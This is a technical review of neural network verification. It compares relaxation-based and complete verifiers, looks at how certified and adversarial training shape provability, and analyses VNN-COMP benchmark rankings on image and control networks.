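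The barrier applies only to methods that relax ReLUs one at a time from their input ranges. The tighter single-ReLU relaxation in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gets past it, and so does PRIMA. The SRI Lab's results for PRIMA still vary with training:

- On a DiffAI-trained MNIST ConvBig at 0.3, it proved 775 images out of at most 804 that could be robust.
- On a nine-layer MNIST network with ordinary training at 0.015, it proved 624 out of at most 911.
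- On two CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD, both at 2/255, it proved 446 out of at most 482 on ConvSmall and 483 out of at most 613 on the larger ConvBig.

Salman and colleagues thought the barrier did not have to be a problem for everyone. Researchers who want a network with high certified accuracy can train one for which the relaxation is accurate. Someone who has to verify an existing network does not have that option.

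### What running times reveal about training

Müller and colleagues rewrote DeepPoly for graphics processors in a verifier called GPUPoly, which gives the same bounds with less computation. GPUPoly first runs interval arithmetic through the network. If the intervals show that a ReLU is stable, substituting backward can't improve its relaxation, so GPUPoly skips that step. Its running time therefore depends heavily on how many ReLUs interval arithmetic can prove stable.

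The tests included two CIFAR-10 architectures that each had a PGD-trained and a DiffAI-trained version. GPUPoly was compared with CROWN-IBP, a verifier that is faster on most networks but less precise. CROWN-IBP is named after a certified training method that uses the same bounds. Each network was tested on 1,000 images.

| Network | Training | Epsilon | Correctly classified | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly | GPUPoly median time |
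|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny, 311,000 units | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 0 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNetTiny, 311,000 units | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 203 | 244 | 0.004 s |
| ResNet18, 558,000 units | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18, 558,000 units | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 | 0.017 s |

On ResNet18, the typical query was over 20,000 times faster after DiffAI training, even though epsilon was almost 16 times as large. But the DiffAI-trained network classified fewer than half as many images correctly. A minority of queries on DiffAI networks took far longer than the median because intervals sometimes left too many ReLUs unresolved.

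GPUPoly's speedup over the original DeepPoly program also depended on how the network was trained. The median times that Müller and colleagues report imply a speedup of about 900 to 1,900 times on ordinary networks and 22,000 to 68,000 times on DiffAI networks, though their text puts the gain on ordinary networks at no more than 250 times, which doesn't match these medians. PGD-trained networks gained least. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, a poster on the same work, Serre, Müller and colleagues say that GPUPoly has the same running time as DeepPoly on PGD-trained networks, but they give no timings. A graphics processor should help on any network, so they may mean that skipping steps saves no time on these.

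How much DeepPoly's extra precision helped also depended on the network. On the ordinary ConvSuper network, CROWN-IBP proved none of the 9,901 correctly classified images robust, while GPUPoly proved 8,885. On an MNIST network trained with CROWN-IBP's bounds, CROWN-IBP proved 9,332 of 9,820 images robust and GPUPoly proved 9,338.

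## Training experiments: networks changed so that proofs become easier

The MIPVerify and DeepPoly experiments mostly used borrowed networks or networks trained with existing methods. Other researchers changed the training to make proofs easier. Some kept adversarial training but removed the network features that slow down a complete solver, while others trained directly on the bound that a relaxation computes.

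### Sparse weights and stable ReLUs

Xiao and colleagues began with adversarial training on MNIST at epsilon = 0.1, using the same 4,804-ReLU design as Wong and Kolter. They added one measure at a time and ran MIPVerify on each version.

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable ReLUs | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
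| penalty on the absolute size of weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| ReLUs that rarely switch replaced by 0 or z | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| penalty on unstable ReLUs | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.49 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each. The other rows cover the full test set, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The proved share rose from 19% to 89.13% with little change in test accuracy, even though the solver had a thirtieth of the time.

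Most of this gain came before any penalty on unstable ReLUs was added. The half-width of a first-layer ReLU's input range is epsilon times the sum of its absolute weights, so penalizing those weights narrows the range. This penalty cut the number of unstable ReLUs by two-thirds. Setting the tiny weights to zero left that number almost unchanged but halved the solving time, presumably because it left the solver a smaller program to work on.

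The last measure adds a term to the training loss for each ReLU:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

Here l and u are bounds on the ReLU's input over the box around a training image. Their product is negative exactly when l and u have opposite signs, which is when the ReLU looks unstable.

| l | u | 1 + u·l | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −3 | 0.995 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.635 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | −0.941 |

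A simple count of unstable ReLUs would be useless for training, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count the same, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. The tanh function replaces the count with a smooth penalty, but the penalty's curve is steep only in the middle. Around the second row of the table, a small change in u·l changes the penalty by about 0.6 times as much, and around the first row by only 0.01 times as much. The penalty therefore mainly affects ReLUs that are already fairly close to stable.

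Xiao and colleagues compute the bounds l and u with interval arithmetic, which can label a stable ReLU unstable but never the reverse. The penalty therefore applies to every unstable ReLU and to some stable ones. In the third layer of the network trained without the penalty, plain interval arithmetic labeled about 70 ReLUs unstable, compared with 32 under MIPVerify's tighter bounds. For the smaller networks, Xiao and colleagues used a refined version of interval arithmetic that cancels terms passing through ReLUs known to be active, which reduced the count from about 70 to 43.

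On MNIST, the stability penalty made solving 4 to 13 times faster for epsilons from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A heavier penalty made solving 65 times faster but lowered accuracy by a full point.

The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, at 1.6 to 3.7 times, and the losses in accuracy were larger. At 8/255, the share of images proved robust rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and the share of images still classified correctly under PGD attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in the proved share mainly to faster solving, which let MIPVerify finish more proofs before the time limit.

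This kind of training helped a complete solver compete with relaxations, so making networks easier to verify did not automatically favor relaxations over search. On MNIST at epsilon = 0.3, the solver's certified accuracy was 80.68%, compared with 56.90% for Wong's group and 82% for DiffAI, whose figure comes from 500 images. On CIFAR-10, DiffAI's 35.2% was well ahead of the solver's result at 8/255, though DiffAI used a slightly smaller epsilon.

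### Training on an upper bound

Certified training uses the relaxation inside the training loop. Wong and Kolter use a dual problem to bound how far each wrong label's score could rise relative to the correct label's, and minimize the classification loss at those worst-case values. Raghunathan's group adds its semidefinite bound to the loss and adjusts the bound and the weights together. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* calls this an adaptive regularizer. DiffAI passes a shape containing every allowed version of an image through the network and minimizes a worst-case loss over the output shape. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* describes a later version that has a small language for combining this loss with the ordinary one and could train a 34-layer residual network.

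### Interval bound propagation

Gowal and colleagues tried the same idea with the crudest relaxation, interval arithmetic. The ranges start as the box around a training image, and each layer turns their midpoints m and half-widths r into Wm + b and |W|r, as before. At the output, the method forms worst-case scores by giving the correct label its lower bound and every other label its upper bound.

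Gowal and colleagues merge the final layer with the comparison of scores, which avoids some of the looseness in the interval bounds. Suppose the last hidden unit p lies between 1 and 2, the correct label's score is 3p, and a wrong label's score is 2p. If the method bounds each score separately, the correct label's score could be as low as 3 and the wrong label's as high as 4, so the proof fails. If it subtracts the scores first, it gets 2p − 3p = −p, which is at most −1, and the proof succeeds.

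The training loss combines ordinary and worst-case performance:

L = κ × loss(actual scores) + (1 − κ) × loss(worst-case scores)

Training is ordinary when κ = 1 and uses only the bound when κ = 0. It starts at κ = 1 and slowly lowers κ to 1/2 or 0, whichever works better, while epsilon rises from 0 to its target over the same steps. On MNIST, both changes begin after 2,000 of the 60,000 training steps and take 10,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, they take 50,000 of 100,000 steps.

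The gradual increase in epsilon is essential. In tests on MNIST at 0.4, no network trained without it got above 11.35% accuracy, about what a network would get by giving every image the same label. Intervals on an untrained network are so wide that the worst-case loss is of little use for training. The target epsilon can differ from the one used in testing. For example, the best MNIST network for 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

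Interval training takes little compute. On one GPU, a pass through the MNIST training data took 3.5 seconds for a small network, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for the Wong group's method. Gowal and colleagues could therefore train larger networks and try many more settings.

They then verified the trained networks twice, once with intervals alone and once with MIPVerify's exact MILP encoding. Verified error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or the method fails to prove robust.

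| Dataset | Epsilon | Verified error, intervals | Verified error, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

On MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.3, a complete solver given ten minutes per image proved robustness for 16 more images out of 10,000 than two passes of interval arithmetic had. Interval arithmetic is usually far too loose to prove anything useful about an ordinary network, but these networks had been trained to suit it. More precise verifiers can't show much advantage on networks trained this way.

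The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the solver recovered almost six percentage points. This is consistent with how the bounds behave on small input boxes. Once every ReLU is stable, linear bounds are exact, but interval bounds still lose the cancellation between layers. Wong's group also did slightly better than interval training at 2/255, with a published verified error of 46.11%. A benchmark at 2/255 can therefore distinguish verifiers more clearly than one at 8/255, even when both use interval-trained networks.

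### Proofs that need the matching relaxation

Raghunathan's and Wong's groups had already found that their bounds did badly on each other's networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested this more systematically. They trained the same MNIST networks with several relaxations and then tried to verify each network with all of them. One relaxation was CROWN, which bounds each ReLU with the same lines as DeepPoly. The table gives the share of test images proved robust on a small convolutional network. (The paper's column headings for DeepZ and CROWN seem to be swapped, judging by its other results, so the table switches them back.)

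| Trained with | Epsilon | Proved by intervals | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intervals | 0.1 | 94.6% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| DeepZ | 0.1 | 12.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| CROWN | 0.1 | 0.1% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| intervals | 0.3 | 86.8% | 12.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepZ | 0.3 | 0.4% | 69.8% | 74.0% |
| CROWN | 0.3 | 0% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

At 0.3, results from the interval-trained network alone would suggest that intervals verify much better than DeepPoly's bounds, while results from the CROWN-trained network alone would suggest that intervals are worthless. DeepZ and CROWN are similar enough that each works on networks trained with the other. At 0.1 both also work on the interval-trained convolutional network, but on a fully connected network trained with intervals, DeepZ proved only 44.7% of images and CROWN 67%, compared with 89.5% for intervals.

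A tighter relaxation can prove less than intervals. For example, if a ReLU's input z runs from −1 to 3, intervals give an output y of at least 0. DeepPoly uses the lower line y ≥ z, which allows −1, and DeepZ's sloping line allows −0.75. These lines usually help because they let terms cancel across layers, but an interval-trained network may depend on many units having a lower bound of exactly 0.

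A linear program over the triangles keeps both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, so its bounds are never looser than the intervals it starts from. The mismatch is therefore mainly a problem for fast bound propagation. Gowal and colleagues used the MILP encoding so that no training method would gain from being paired with its own verifier. This makes the comparison of training methods fair, but it doesn't make the resulting networks a fair test of verifiers.

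A tight enough relaxation can also give useful guarantees for networks that were not trained with it. The semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues introduced in late 2018 did this for three networks. One was an adversarially trained MNIST network, for which it gave guarantees at epsilon = 0.1. Earlier work had certified such networks only up to about epsilon = 0.05.

### Why looser bounds trained better networks

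Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations were worse for training the convolutional MNIST network at epsilon 0.3, even though such relaxations prove more about ordinary networks. They scored tightness by measuring how many images each relaxation could prove robust on an ordinary network as epsilon grew, and taking the area under the resulting curve.

| Relaxation used for training and proof | Tightness score | Proved robust after training |
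|---|---|---|
| intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| intervals, with exact formulas for stable ReLUs | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN, with interval bounds on inner layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

With perfect optimization, training with a relaxation that is always tighter would give results at least as good as training with a looser one, because the tighter relaxation proves at least as many images robust even on the best weights found with the looser one. When tighter relaxations give worse results, the cause must therefore be that gradient descent fails to find good weights.

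Jovanović and colleagues identify two causes. One is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is max(0, z) + 1, where z = x + w and w is a weight to be trained. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum output is 1, and interval bounds give exactly that. CROWN also gives 1 when w is at or just below 0, because it then uses 0 as the lower bound on max(0, z). When w rises just above 0, CROWN uses z instead, and the bound on the output drops from 1 to w, which is nearly 0. The gradient does not reflect such drops, and a large network can have many of them.

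DeepZ's bounds are continuous, but they depend on the weights in a more complicated way than interval bounds, which are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. DeepZ's slope, u/(u − l), is a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, and later layers multiply and add such ratios. In the worst case, the degree of the resulting formula grows exponentially with depth, and gradient descent is more likely to settle in a poor local optimum. Jovanović and colleagues tried many modified relaxations that each fixed one of these faults, but the fixes tended to worsen another property, and none did better than intervals.

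DeepZ training was an exception to this pattern at epsilon = 0.1, where it did slightly better than interval training on both MNIST networks, leading by three points on the fully connected one. Methods that combine relaxations can also do better than interval training. A schedule that begins with CROWN-style bounds and gradually shifts to intervals reached 77.9% on the fully connected network at epsilon = 0.3, compared with 74.0% for intervals alone.

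*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the loss so that gradient descent can work with tighter bounds. It also notes that the leading methods of the time deliberately trained with interval bounds too narrow to be sound, because sound ones constrained the network too much. Proving robustness after training still requires a sound verifier. Plain interval bounds are looser on networks trained with unsound bounds, and some of these networks are hard to verify.

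The paradox means that certified training did not favor the tightest relaxation. The highest certified accuracies at large epsilons came from networks suited to interval bounds, where DeepPoly's extra precision could be useless or even harmful.

### Lost accuracy and missing results

Gowal and colleagues trained networks of the same designs in four ways and published the best result for each. Their comparison shows that a ranking by verified error leaves out some differences between the training methods.

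| Dataset and epsilon | Training | Test error | Error under PGD | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | ordinary | 0.65% | 99.63% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | adversarial | 0.70% | 3.73% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Wong's group | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | interval | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 15.54% | 42.01% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | interval | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
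| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary | 16.66% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 20.33% | 75.95% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | interval | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

A dash means that the MILP solver and its linear fallback could not improve on the trivial bound of 100% error within the time allowed. On MNIST at 0.3, the adversarially trained network made fewer mistakes than the interval-trained one, both on clean images and under PGD, and may be the more robust network. But its true error could be anywhere from 3.73% to 100%, so it can't be included in comparisons based on proofs. A verifier that could narrow that range would be very useful, but a benchmark containing only the rows with numbers would not measure that improvement.

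Jovanović and colleagues found the same pattern with relaxations. On a convolutional MNIST network trained against PGD at epsilon 0.3, the best of their five relaxations proved only 11.9% of images robust. With certified training on the same design, even the worst method reached 69.8%. Some adversarially trained networks are easier to verify, however. Xiao and colleagues proved 77.99% of images robust at the same epsilon on one with sparse weights and pruned ReLUs but no stability penalty.

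In a more recent example, training mattered much more than the choice of relaxation. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) compares automatically generated relaxations with handcrafted ones. On a three-layer convolutional CIFAR-10 network, both had a precision (probably the share of properties proved) of 0.96 after DiffAI training and 0.01 after PGD training. The two relaxations tied on every ReLU network in the comparison, so these results do not show which is better.

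Interval training reduced accuracy on unmodified images slightly on MNIST but severely on CIFAR-10. At an epsilon of 8/255, the interval-trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified half the unmodified images, three times as many as the ordinarily trained network. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and an epsilon of 1/255, interval training raised test error from 48.84% to 84.04%, and the verified error was 93.87%. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of interval-trained networks were unusually sparse, and concluded that the method strongly limits what a network of a given size can learn.

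### How much depends on the random seed

Most of these experiments trained one network per setting. The random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training data, so a different seed gives a different network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed. They then ran α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that combines bound propagation with branch and bound, on 100 test images per network with a five-minute limit per query.

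| Epsilon | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of test accuracy was only 0.057 points. On a second dataset, used for detecting frost in photographs of the Martian surface, the standard deviation of the proved share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these figures with the largest improvements, of 2.04 to 9.85 points, in 11 papers on certified robustness. None of the 11 papers reported confidence intervals.

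This comparison is weaker evidence against certified training than it appears, because Le and Cao used ordinary training. They also chose epsilons at which the average proved share falls from high to low, where small differences between networks matter most. They stopped each training run once test accuracy passed a threshold, which helps explain why accuracy varied so little.

Interval-trained networks vary much less. Over ten seeds at epsilon = 0.3, Jovanović and colleagues found standard deviations between 0.56 and 2.45 points on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. Interval training's lead of more than 16 points over CROWN on the convolutional MNIST network is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller leads are less certain. On the fully connected network, the published 74.0% for intervals was the best of ten seeds. The mean was 70.7%, almost the same as the 70.5% from a single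 run of CROWN with interval inner bounds.

The seed study's results for ordinary networks are a strong reason for caution about published comparisons of verification difficulty after ordinary, adversarial and certified training. These comparisons often rest on one network of each kind, including the one that found a 39-fold difference in MIPVerify's solving times. When researchers test two verifiers on the same network, different seeds can't explain the gap between them, but the size of the gap could still depend on which network they happened to train.

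Since a proof concerns a particular network, a developer could train several and keep the best. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on test data. They also split their 100 images into halves and checked whether the same networks did well on both. The correlation between halves was at least 0.966 on MNIST but as low as 0.311 on the Mars images. Choosing the best seed does not invalidate any individual proof, but a developer who does this needs fresh images to estimate how often the network will be provably robust in use.

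### The case for co-design

The strongest defense of training for verification is that a proof is often the goal. A developer who must guarantee a classifier's behavior and is free to choose the network has little use for one that is probably robust but that nobody can verify. A slightly less accurate network that can be proved robust on most inputs may be the better product. On this view, fitting the network to the verifier is good engineering, like designing a machine so that its parts are easy to inspect.

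Xiao and colleagues argue that sparse weights and stable ReLUs should help any complete verifier based on linear programming or MILP, whereas certified training often ties a network to one relaxation. They also expect these changes to tighten relaxations, since unstable ReLUs are the main source of relaxation error, and to help with properties other than robustness. Their experiments tested only MIPVerify and L-infinity queries, but the reasoning follows from how these methods work and would also apply to a control network.

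The case for co-design is persuasive on MNIST, where interval training at a perturbation radius of 0.3 gave a network with 98.3% test accuracy and proofs for 92% of images. It is much weaker on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where getting proofs for 32% of images meant accepting a classifier that is wrong half the time.

It is also reasonable to test a network and a verifier as a pair. If Gowal and colleagues want to show that interval training produces provable classifiers, they are right to use a network made for intervals. But the result is weak evidence about which verifier would do best on networks that other people have already trained.

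## Comparisons across benchmarks: the same verifiers on control networks and image classifiers

If the move from control networks to image classifiers affected which methods looked best, verifiers should rank differently on the two kinds of benchmark. Bunel and colleagues ran several verifiers on both kinds between 2018 and 2020, and an annual competition has since done so on a larger scale.

### Input splitting against MILP on small networks

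In their 2018 comparison, Bunel and colleagues ran Reluplex, Planet, a MILP solver and several of their own branch-and-bound methods, allowing each two hours per property on a single processor core. The MILP solver, which they called MIPplanet, combined Tjeng and Tedrake's encoding with bounds from Planet's triangle relaxations. Their own best method, BaBSB, splits the range of whichever input looks most promising under Wong and Kolter's fast bound, then recomputes every triangle relaxation for each half.

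These methods differed little on Ehlers's vehicle-collision queries. Most solved all 500 when given about ten seconds for each, and Reluplex, Planet and MIPplanet were especially fast. The differences were large on ACAS Xu. BaBSB settled 98.40% of the properties within an hour, while Reluplex, the best of the existing methods, settled 79.26% after two hours. BaBSB reached 79.26% in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took.

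Much of BaBSB's lead came from how it chose splits. A version that always halved the widest input range had to examine about ten times as many cases. Splitting inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference in itself, but it made the fast bound usable for choosing splits. The rest of the lead came from tighter bounds, which were thus already useful on a control benchmark. A variant that split ReLUs as Planet does, but rebuilt the triangles for every case, did far better than Planet. Tight bounds also helped MILP, which became much slower on ACAS Xu when its bounds came from interval arithmetic instead of the triangles.

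The base problem in the PCAMNIST set has 10 inputs, four layers of 25 ReLUs and a margin of 1,000 between the scores for "odd" and "even". Each of the other problems changes one of these settings:

| Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 to 784 |
| Layers | 2 to 7 |
| ReLUs per layer | 10 to 100 |
| Margin | −10,000 to 10,000 |

No method solved more than half of the 27 problems, and Bunel and colleagues name no overall leader. This set is the closest thing to a controlled test of input dimension. All the solvers slowed down similarly, so it gives little sign that the number of inputs alone changes how the methods rank. But the test is small, with only six values for the number of inputs and a newly trained network for each. The networks also differed in accuracy, from 87.3% with 5 inputs to 98.6% with 784.

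### The order changes on MNIST

The 2020 version of the study added L-infinity robustness queries on two convolutional MNIST networks. One was the 4,804-ReLU design with Wong and Kolter's certified training, and the other was a reduced version with 1,226 ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues first tried the methods on easier queries, with a 100-second limit. BaBSB, which had won on ACAS Xu, solved some of them but did much worse than MIPplanet. Reluplex and Planet solved none.

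A new method called BaBSR did best. It uses a single backward pass through the network to estimate how much splitting each unstable ReLU would raise the lower bound, then splits the ReLU with the highest estimate. BaBSB, which splits the input box instead, would have to bound 1,568 half-boxes to choose one split for an MNIST image, compared with 10 for an ACAS Xu query.

BaBSR also uses looser bounds on the inner layers, taking the tighter of interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's bound. The method that recomputed the tightest available bounds for every case solved none of the easier queries, because it spent too long on linear programs. On these larger networks, computing looser bounds quickly and examining more cases worked better. The change of benchmark favored fast relaxations over tight ones and ReLU splits over input splits.

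The study also included TwinStream, a set of 81 artificial problems in which the units of a layer are strongly correlated. The table shows how the verifiers' ranking changed across benchmarks.

| Problems | Inputs | BaBSB (splits inputs) | BaBSR (splits ReLUs) | MIPplanet (MILP) | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | best | not run | no better than Reluplex | best of the older methods |
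| MNIST, easier queries | 784 | solved some | best | solved all | solved none |
| TwinStream | 5 to 25 | among the worst | poor | best | gave several wrong answers |

The ranking of BaBSB and MIPplanet reverses between ACAS Xu and MNIST, but the two benchmarks differed in more than the number of inputs. The MNIST networks were convolutional and trained for provable robustness, and MIPplanet used bounds on them that took less computation than those it used on ACAS Xu. MIPplanet's perfect score in the table is uninformative, because Bunel and colleagues defined the easier queries as those it could solve within 100 seconds. The TwinStream results show that input splitting can fail even when a network has few inputs.

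Differences in linear-programming software also complicate the comparison. Reluplex and Planet used GLPK, while the other methods used Gurobi. MIPVerify had run about ten times faster with Gurobi than with GLPK.

The verifiers ranked differently even on the two MNIST networks. ERAN, the complete verifier from DeepPoly's developers, did worse than MIPplanet on the reduced network and better on the full one. BaBSR led on most queries, but MIPplanet did slightly better on the hardest queries about the reduced network. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's estimates become unreliable after many splits. BaBSR could make far more splits on the reduced network before time ran out, because a linear program took only 0.17 seconds to solve, compared with several seconds on the full network.

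### Relaxations also won on aircraft networks

BaBSB computes its bounds with Ehlers's triangle relaxation, so its result on ACAS Xu was already a success for relaxation combined with splitting. ReluVal, the predecessor of Neurify, also outperformed Reluplex on these networks in 2018. It splits the input ranges and bounds each piece with a form of interval arithmetic that tracks how units depend on the inputs.

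A later verifier, nnenum, represents the values a network can produce as sets with linear constraints. At an unstable ReLU, it either splits the set or encloses both pieces in one larger set. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, a slide deck on this approach, reports that running times on 186 ACAS Xu queries in 2017 ranged from seconds to days, with some queries unsolved. In the 2026 competition, nnenum proved all 139 true properties among these queries without a graphics processor and with a time limit of under two minutes per query.

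This is the main evidence against the idea that image benchmarks made relaxations successful. Relaxation-based methods would have replaced Reluplex even if everyone had kept testing on aircraft networks. But the methods that did best on ACAS Xu relied heavily on splitting, and several split inputs. Image benchmarks could still have influenced which relaxations researchers developed and how much they relied on bounds without search.

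### Who chooses the competition's benchmarks

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) began in 2020. The first event was mainly meant to share benchmarks and did not rank the tools. The competition's *vnn comp* repository describes most of that year's benchmarks as image classifiers, chiefly for MNIST, with ACAS Xu as the exception. A group at Imperial College London entered Venus, a MILP verifier, and VeriNet, which is based on symbolic intervals. SAIL (2020), the group's own account, reports that both were among the best on several benchmarks. Neither approach had clearly displaced the other, even on mostly image benchmarks.

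Image robustness now makes up a smaller share. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 benchmarks in the main track. Seven of them (29%) test whether an image classifier gives the same answer when pixels change within fixed limits. These seven contain 903 of the track's 3,373 queries. Other benchmarks cover aircraft taxiing, power grids, database software and sentence classification. Some of these use images but allow different changes, such as a small camera movement or a sheared digit.

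Anyone can propose a benchmark, and the proposer sets its time limits. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and a secondary track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rule, which put 16 benchmarks in the main track that year and nine in the secondary track. Each benchmark counts equally in the final score, however many queries it contains. A team therefore has an incentive to vote for problems that its tool can handle.

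Teams also propose many of the problems. In 2020 the Imperial College group supplied three MNIST networks. The next year the group's tool, VeriNet, did best on the competition's fully connected MNIST networks, according to SAIL's *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award* (2021). If these were the same networks, the tool did best on problems its own developers had supplied. In 2026 the developers of competing tools proposed six of the seven image-robustness sets. The α,β-CROWN team proposed three of those six, and seven of the 24 main-track sets.

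α,β-CROWN had the best score, alone or tied, on all 17 main-track sets that its team had not proposed. Another tool beat it on only three sets, all proposed by its own team. The scores therefore don't suggest that it won because of its team's proposals. Proposals can still influence a field in ways the scores don't show, for example by steering other developers toward certain network types and training methods.

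### ACAS Xu and images in 2026

The table shows how many properties each selected tool proved in 2026. It leaves out counterexamples, which tools often find with an attack instead of a relaxation. A dash means the published results have no entry for the tool, either because it did not take part or timed out on every query.

| Set (queries) | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Bright | CORA | SuperSimple |
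|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186) | 139 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 133 | 137 | 54 |
| Small MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks (180) | 25 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 23 | 21 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 (200) | 127 | 125 | 104 | 88 | 89 | – | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 139 | 139 | 100 | 75 | 104 | – | 0 |
| Networks with recent certified training (60) | 27 | 22 | 16 | 6 | – | – | 0 |
| VGG-16 (18) | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 | – | – | – |
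| Vision transformers (200) | 123 | 111 | 63 | 70 | – | – | – |

On the seventh image set, which contains traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights, the tools found counterexamples but proved nothing.

The leading tools now perform almost equally well on ACAS Xu, but the ranking of the tools below them differs between ACAS Xu and the image benchmarks. CORA, which bounds outputs with zonotopes and splits both inputs and ReLUs, proved four more ACAS Xu properties than Bright, a verifier based on linear bound propagation. Bright proved a total of 193 properties on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where CORA took part but neither proved nor disproved any. PyRAT, which also uses zonotopes, beat Bright on ACAS Xu but did much worse than Bright on TinyImageNet. PyRAT's developers say it splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, which fits the pattern Bunel and colleagues had found.

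A newer ACAS Xu set in the secondary track was harder for these tools. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its properties, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28. PyRAT did better than Vibecheck on these control queries, although Vibecheck proved more on every image set in the table.

α,β-CROWN came first overall in the main track with 2,344.0 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Ladner and colleagues conclude, as in the previous year, that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

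The seven image sets account for all of α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck. On those sets, α,β-CROWN's published scores add up to 660.9 points and Vibecheck's to 591.1. On the other 17, Vibecheck was slightly ahead, by 1,687.5 to 1,683.1, because of a single wrong answer by α,β-CROWN. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns only 10. The order of PyRAT and NeuralSAT also reverses between the two groups, but NeuralSAT lost all its points on two of the non-image sets through wrong answers. These changes in the totals are weaker evidence than the changes in the number of proofs.

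SuperSimple gives a more direct measure of what relaxations can do without search. It tries a PGD attack, then computes CROWN's linear bounds and a version with optimized slopes, and it never splits a query into cases. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, or 39%. On an aircraft-taxiing set with four inputs it proved 14 of 59, and on a set of safety certificates for controllers it proved none of six. By contrast, it proved 120 of 121 properties of malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs, and 21 of the 25 that any listed tool proved on the small image networks. (Another 28 queries in that image set remain open, so the true share could be lower.)

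These results support the idea that wide-ranging control queries need more search than many classifier queries. The zeros on CIFAR-100 do not contradict this, because the proposers removed the queries that basic CROWN bounds could prove; they had also used CROWN to train those networks. At least four of the seven image sets include networks trained partly on a bound, so comparing the image sets with ACAS Xu still partly compares training methods.

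Bound propagation with branch and bound can also dominate on control problems. On a benchmark with only six inputs that tests whether a neural controller keeps a small flying robot stable, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the 80 properties, and no other tool proved any. But α,β-CROWN's developers proposed this benchmark and trained the controller with a form of certified training that includes branch and bound, so training networks to be easier to verify is no longer confined to images.

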